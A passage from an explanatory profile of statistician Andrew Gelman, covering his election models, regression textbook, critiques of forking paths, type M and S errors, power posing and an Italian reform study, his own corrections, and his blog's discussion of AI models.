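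Invented figures show how both can be true. In a poor state, 70% of rich voters and 50% of poor voters choose the Republican. In a rich state, 45% of rich voters and 40% of poor voters do. If 30% of voters in the poor state are rich and 60% in the rich state, the Republican wins 56% of the vote in the poor state and 43% in the rich one. The real data in the book showed a similar pattern. Income made a large difference to voting in poor states and little in rich ones, so the states differed mainly in how their richer residents voted. Gelman and Shalizi used this voting model as their example of model checking.

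Only half of the pattern has clearly lasted. Most of the richest states still vote Democratic, and Kamala Harris won nearly all of them in 2024. But in that year's national exit poll, she was slightly ahead among voters with household incomes above $100,000 and slightly behind among the rest. Nationally, richer voters no longer lean Republican as they did when the book came out. The pattern may not have reversed within states, though, because many high earners live in Democratic states.

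### Forecasts for *The Economist*

In 2020 Gelman helped *The Economist* forecast the presidential election, as an unpaid collaborator. The model combined past results, economic data and presidential approval with hundreds of state and national polls. It did not use MRP, because most pollsters publish only totals, not individual answers. It allowed for some polling companies favouring one side, and for a possible error of roughly 3 points either way shared by all of them.

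On the eve of the election, the model gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning. It predicted that he would get between 51.5% and 57.3% of the two-party vote and between 259 and 415 electoral votes. He won with 52% and 306, both within the predicted ranges, though his vote share was close to the bottom. In both Michigan and Wisconsin, the model forecast 54% and he got 51%.

Critics called the model overconfident. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver founded, had given Biden an 89% chance, and betting markets had for months put his chances lower than the model did. Gelman conceded that the polling error was "on the high end of what we were anticipating". He attributed part of the gap with the markets to hopeful bettors, and part to things his model left out, such as differences in turnout and disputes over postal votes. In hindsight he wished he had shown how the forecast would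 change with the size of the national polling error. Biden's victory doesn't establish whether the model's 97% or FiveThirtyEight's 89% was the better figure. The errors in the states provide a little more evidence, but they mostly went the same way, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

Gelman worked on the magazine's forecast again in 2024. This time the leading forecasters rated the race close to even and gave Kamala Harris and Donald Trump each a good chance of winning all seven swing states. Polls put Harris at 51% or 52% of the two-party vote. She got just under 50%, and Trump won all seven states.

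The computer scientist Ben Recht and the literary scholar Leif Weatherby wrote that 2024 was the year "the election forecasters gave up". They said the result was supposed to be very close, and that forecasters should have been able to warn of a sweep. Gelman replied on his blog in *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025). He wrote that forecasting even odds is no more giving up than forecasting a 50% chance of rain, and that the forecasters had explicitly warned of a sweep. When polls are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same direction everywhere, so a small error can mean that one candidate wins every close state.

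He is right about what the forecasters said. But an even forecast is compatible with either winner, so voters learn little from it about who will win. Gelman largely agrees. He thinks there are far too many polls and that the fundamentals provide most of the useful information, and he credits forecasters who did better by using other data. One of them, Harry Crane, used party registration and early voting and made Trump a two-to-one favourite.

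### *Regression and Other Stories*

Elections also provide one of the first examples in *Regression and Other Stories* (2020), the textbook Gelman wrote with Jennifer Hill and Aki Vehtari. Gelman and Hill's earlier book, *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models* (2007), covered ordinary regression and then multilevel models. When they revised it, they turned the first half into *Regression and Other Stories* and left multilevel models for another volume.

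The election example fits a straight line to the presidential elections from 1952 to 2012:

incumbent party's vote (%) = 46.3 + 3.0 × economic growth (%)

With growth of about 2% before the 2016 election, the line predicts 52.3% of the two-party vote for Hillary Clinton. Past results varied around the line with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so a student can simulate thousands of possible results from a bell curve centred on 52.3% with that spread. Clinton gets more than half the vote in about 72% of them. She got 51% but lost the presidency, which is decided by the electoral college, while the model predicts only the popular vote.

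The book uses simulation throughout so that students can see how much an estimate varies by chance. Students also try out methods on invented data, as in *Bayesian Workflow*. The book introduces prediction early because it makes students consider the uncertainty in a model as well as its best estimate.

Gelman, Hill and Vehtari are equally careful about cause and effect. In one of the book's examples, a regression shows that taller people earn more on average, but not what would happen to someone's pay if they grew an inch. They therefore teach students to read a coefficient first as a comparison, and then to ask whether an experiment or further assumptions would justify calling it an effect. They cover significance tests briefly and spend much of that space on the tests' problems, because testing against an effect of exactly zero seldom answers a researcher's question.

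The approach is more demanding than a book of recipes, both for teachers and for students, who have to write code from the start. Gelman and Vehtari followed it in 2024 with *Active Statistics*, a collection of stories, games and demonstrations for courses in regression and causal inference.

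## What does he use his blog for, and how have his criticisms been received?

Gelman started his blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, in October 2004, largely as a place for his research group to share ideas. He still uses it to try out code, comment on elections and answer readers, many of whom send him papers they doubt.

Gelman does not write every post on his blog. The opening line usually shows when someone else is writing, as in *Blokjutsu*, a 2026 post by the Stan developer Bob Carpenter about a program for generating images. Other regular authors include Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and Phil Price, a consultant who works on energy use in buildings. Readers who miss the opening line can easily credit Gelman with other people's opinions, especially about AI.

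Gelman also wrote for the Monkey Cage, a political science blog that John Sides and colleagues founded in 2007 and *The Washington Post* hosted from 2013 to 2022. He often published the same post on both blogs, and the *Washington Monthly* also carried his posts. The Monkey Cage's successor is Good Authority, where he revised his explanation of swings in the polls. He also publishes a Substack newsletter, *The Future of Statistical Modeling*.

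He has coined or collected many names for statistical mistakes and has listed them on the blog since 2009. An independent website, *Andrew Gelman’s Statistical Lexicon Explorer* (2026), illustrates all 155 entries with simulations. Two of the ideas behind his criticism, forking paths and type M and type S errors, help explain the replication crisis.

### Forking paths

In 2015 a large group of researchers, the Open Science Collaboration, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were on average about half as large.

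One explanation was that researchers had tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), Gelman and Eric Loken argued that honest researchers who run a single analysis can have the same problem. In their example, a psychologist thinks that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the difference appears only among men, she can explain that men care more about the military, and she can find a reason if it appears only among women too. She runs one test, but she would have run another if the data had come out differently.

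Suppose five independent comparisons could each have counted as support for her theory. The chance that pure noise makes at least one of them significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, rather than the 5% implied by the p-value in her paper.

Researchers can avoid this by fixing the analysis before they see the data, or by reporting every comparison they might have made. In *The cargo cult continues* (2018), Gelman objects only to using p-values to choose which results to report. He does not want to ban them. A critic can imagine alternative analyses for almost any study, so forking paths show that a p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, but not whether the finding is true.

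### Why significant results exaggerate

A type M error overstates the size of an effect, and a type S error gets its direction wrong. Gelman and John Carlin explained in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) how to estimate the risk of both.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study claiming that attractive parents have more daughters. Interviewers in a large American survey had rated people's looks on a five-point scale. Among the children of those in the top category, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher than among the other respondents' children, with a standard error of 3.3. That difference is statistically significant, but far larger than almost any known effect on the sex of babies. Most factors known to affect it change the proportion of girls by less than 2 points, and even famine changes it by only about 3. Gelman and Carlin therefore considered true differences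 of 0.1 to 1 point.

To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 1.96 × 3.3, or about 6.5 points. If the true difference is at most 1 point, every significant estimate will be at least six times too large. The average overstatement is

exaggeration = E(|d|, given that |d| > 1.96s) / |D|

where d is the estimate, s its standard error and D the true difference. With a true difference of 0.1 points, a significant estimate is on average 77 times too large, and 46% of significant estimates have the wrong sign. With a difference of 1 point, the estimate is still about eight times too large, and about a fifth have the wrong sign.

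The result also depended on comparing the top category with the other four. In a 2009 article, Gelman and David Weakliem used the whole scale and estimated a difference of 4.7 points with a standard error of 4.3, which is not statistically significant. The ratings are also unreliable. In *Constructing a latent-variable model to fit measurement data* (2026), Gelman looked at 14,654 people in the same survey whom interviewers had rated twice. Of the 2,922 people in the top category the first time, only 1,432 were in it the second time. Errors like that would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

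These figures depend on what the analyst assumes about the true effect. If the true difference were 8 points, the study would have had a 68% chance of a significant result, and significant estimates would be only about a fifth too large on average. Gelman and Carlin's method therefore requires evidence from outside the study, and people who disagree about that evidence will disagree about the risk of exaggeration.

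The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a prominent critic of weak research, rejects the idea of type S errors. In *Gelman's Type-S Error*, he calls it a misunderstanding of hypothesis testing. He also thinks Gelman's picture of psychology is outdated and leaves out the field's own debate about significance tests in the 1990s. Part of the disagreement is about which error rate matters. With a true difference of 0.1 points, only about 2.3% of all studies would give a significant result in the wrong direction, so the test keeps such mistakes rare. But journals have tended to publish significant results, and someone who reads only those would find that 46% of them are in the wrong direction.

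### Power posing

In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published an experiment in which 42 people held either expansive or cramped postures for two minutes. Those in the expansive "power poses" had more testosterone and less cortisol afterwards, felt more powerful and were more willing to take a gamble (86% against 60%). Cuddy's 2012 talk about power posing became one of the most watched TED talks. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried a similar experiment with 200 people. The participants also felt more powerful, but the poses had no detectable effect on hormones or risk-taking. Carney, Cuddy and Yap replied that the two experiments differed in several ways, including how long people held the poses.

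In a January 2016 *Slate* article, Gelman and the statistician Kaiser Fung criticised the claim and the journalists who had repeated it. Gelman thought the original claim had an unfair advantage just because it came first. On his blog, he suggested imagining the two studies in reverse order. If the study of 200 people had come first and found nothing, few people would have changed their minds because of a later one with 42.

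Carney changed her mind that September, writing on her website, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real." She said the team had checked the results while still collecting data. For the gambling result, they had a choice of two tests, which gave p-values of 0.052 and 0.05, and they reported the smaller value. Her account is unusually direct evidence of forking paths because she was one of the researchers who made these choices.

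The same month, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, began to circulate. Fiske complained that self-appointed "data police" were attacking researchers on social media, outside any system of review, and damaging their careers. She called this "methodological terrorism", a phrase she removed before publication. The draft named no critics, but many readers assumed she meant Gelman, among others.

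Gelman answered with a long history of the replication crisis. He accused Fiske of following a "research incumbency rule", under which people treat a claim as true once a journal has published it and expect critics to meet a higher standard than its authors. He also argued that critics used blogs partly because journals were reluctant to publish corrections. In a 2017 article, Fiske named him and Schimmack as critics who implied that all of psychology was "inept and misguided". Gelman disputed this, and in *[relevant cat picture]* (2017) he published a correction that the journal had refused to print.

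In October 2017 Susan Dominus wrote about the dispute in *The New York Times Magazine* and presented Gelman as one of Cuddy's most persistent critics. She described how Cuddy had become the public face of a problem that affected her whole field, and how the criticism had isolated her. By then Cuddy had given up her tenure-track job at Harvard. Gelman's response on his blog was mostly about how to design better studies of the same question.

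Later research has largely supported Gelman on the science. A 2022 meta-analysis by Robert Körner and colleagues found that posture affects how people feel about themselves, but found no effect on hormones. The evidence on behaviour was weaker than that on feelings. These findings don't resolve the complaint about his conduct. He was a full professor with a large audience, and he wrote repeatedly about a researcher without tenure whose methods were common in her field. But Cuddy was promoting her claim to millions of people, and a letter to a journal would have reached few of them.

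Gelman separates criticism of published work from personal abuse. In *Overall, I remain a fan of Oliver Sacks*, he doubts that the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes between criticism of unreplicable research and what Pinker has called "social media hate mobs". He is also harsher on some people than on others. In the same post, he accepts that Sacks, the neurologist and author, made up parts of his case studies, but forgives him because he thinks Sacks was still describing something real.

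He has also tried to present criticism as cooperation. In *Criticism as asynchronous collaboration*, Gelman (2022) describes the reanalysis of a political science paper as unspoken teamwork between its authors and readers. Some authors respond in that spirit. When Gelman doubted a study finding that politicians who narrowly win election live years longer than those who narrowly lose, one of its authors, Erik Gahner Larsen, wrote *A response to Andrew Gelman*. He linked to the data and pointed to a second study, which had found an effect of 6.26 years in its most similar sample. The second study is useful support, but if the two samples share many elections, it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

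### The Italian reform

The claim Gelman took up in October 2026 came from *Geographies of discontent* (Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues, 2024). In 2010 Italy forced municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants to run services such as policing and rubbish collection jointly. The researchers concluded that the reform reduced access to services and raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 percentage points. They compared the change in the vote in small municipalities with the change in larger ones, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the reform. In *Profiting from Neoliberalism*, Cremaschi (2025) described the municipalities they compared as otherwise similar.

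Jesse Frederik, a Dutch journalist, became suspicious while reviewing a book by one of the authors, Catherine De Vries. By his account, the book describes a comparison between a village of 4,999 people and one of 5,001, whereas the paper's main result compares all municipalities below the cutoff with all those above it. He downloaded the data, reproduced the 1.5 points and then tested them. Gelman (2026), in *A Dutch journalist shoots down an article*, printed his findings:

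- The estimate shrank towards zero as he restricted the comparison to municipalities closer to 5,000 inhabitants. The paper's own appendix shows the same thing.
- False cutoffs at 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 inhabitants, where the reform changed nothing, also produced significant "effects".
- The same analysis gave an even larger effect in France, which had no comparable reform.
- When he allowed the trend in voting to vary with a municipality's size, the estimate fell from 1.5 points to zero.

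Frederik concluded that far-right support had simply been growing faster in smaller places. His false cutoffs are convincing only if he left out the municipalities below 5,000, because a real effect in those municipalities would also show up in a comparison at 10,000. The French result does not have this weakness. Adjusting for size addresses his explanation most directly, but most of the evidence then comes from municipalities near the cutoff.

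Gelman agreed that "the political scientist got it wrong" and added his own objections. He could not find a regression that adjusted for both population and the earlier far-right vote, and he did not believe the very small standard errors. He wanted to see the data in scatterplots and separate estimates for different regions. But he said that the reform was only one piece of evidence about public services and the far right, and that the authors' broader argument did not depend on it.

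De Vries did respond, though Gelman's post gives her side only as Frederik describes it. She told Frederik's editor that responding to his "AI-generated analysis" would take too much time and that such discussions belonged in a scientific forum. Frederik says he used the AI model Claude to write code, which is not in itself a reason to doubt the results. After his review came out, De Vries replied at length on the political science blog *StukRoodVlees*, arguing in the headline that complex discontent does not fit a single explanation. Frederik says that little of the reply dealt with his finding. The blog would not publish his answer until it had passed peer review, so he sent a comment to the *American Journal of Political Science*, which had published the original paper. The comment was still under review on October 1.

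### His own errors

Gelman has had to correct his own work too. A theorem in his 1993 paper with Terry Speed was false, and they published a correction in 1999. In a paper on whether the Democrats should move left on economic policy, he and Jeffrey Cai miscoded a survey question, which made their analysis of social issues wrong. They corrected it in 2013.

Gelman made a more personal mistake about Christian Hesse, a mathematician who had been at Berkeley with him and who also writes about chess. He called Hesse a plagiarist for retelling other people's chess stories without clear sources. In 2016 he withdrew the charge in a separate post, saying it seemed only right to give the apology "the same status" as the accusation. Hesse's sources were vague and some of the stories were false, but Gelman had no evidence that Hesse had copied anyone's words. Several readers found the apology grudging,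 since Gelman went on to criticise Hesse's scholarship and tease him about his career. Gelman published the correction as prominently as the error, as he asks journals to do, but its tone was closer to what his critics complain about.

### AI

Gelman's academic work on AI began with his criticism of research methods in psychology. *The Worst of Both Worlds* (2022), which he wrote with Hullman and three other researchers, compares how research goes wrong in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists often draw general conclusions from small, noisy samples. Machine-learning researchers have far more data, but they make many unreported choices, such as how to clean the data and how much to tune the rival method, and then imply that a high test score will hold elsewhere. The paper appeared a few months before ChatGPT and dealt mainly with systems that learn to predict labels or numbers, but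 its warning about unreported choices applies equally to later models.

Hullman, Ari Holtzman and Gelman first circulated their essay *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and published it in 2025. They argue that people interpret the output of generative AI much as they interpret art. A viewer can see a picture as a product of its time or as an expression of something timeless, and people face the same uncertainty with a generated image or text. They also consider why generative AI frightens people, but Gelman does not appear to have taken a position on the risks of advanced AI.

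Most of the blog's recent enthusiasm for language models comes from Bob Carpenter, who wrote the post about GPT-5 simplifying Gelman's Stan model. Hullman writes more about how AI affects research. Jessica (2024) argued in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* that nobody can discuss the future of forking paths without considering language models. In November 2026 she called on conferences to stop letting reviewers use AI however they like.

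Gelman's own view falls between Carpenter's and that of Gary Smith, an economist whose debunkings of AI the blog has shared since 2021. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (January 2026), Gelman discussed a test of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The tester asked it about a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves. This changes only the names of the pieces, but the model's answer described new tactics and pitfalls. Smith then asked about noughts and crosses on a board turned by 90 degrees, and the model's answer included advice to turn the board left to challenge experts.

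Gelman compared such answers to those of an intelligent student who bluffs through an essay question without using that intelligence. He suggested thinking of intelligence "as something you do rather than something you are", and guessed that telling the model to concentrate might help. The example was already old, and commenters reported that GPT-5.2's thinking mode saw through the chess puzzle at once, while Gemini 3 failed in fast mode but recognised its mistake in thinking mode. One commenter pointed out that the newer models might have found the answer online.

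These results fit the post's main argument. In that argument, a company claims that AI can do something, and a critic shows that it can't. A year later it can, or nearly can, because many capable people have been working on general improvements. Gelman contrasts this with claims such as the one about attractive parents, which never worked. His argument is a loose forecast, because he does not say which claims will come true or when, and believers can always say a failed prediction needs another year. But he was right that a sceptic's example can go out of date quickly.

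In *Zombie citations* (November 2026), he examined the common complaint that chatbots fill papers with false citations. He checked all six citations of his own joke paper about surveying zombies and found five broadly correct. The sixth, which predated chatbots, wrongly cited the paper as a source for the chance that a single vote decides an election. Six citations are far too few to give a reliable error rate. Researchers would need a larger count of the same kind to tell how much worse AI has made the problem.
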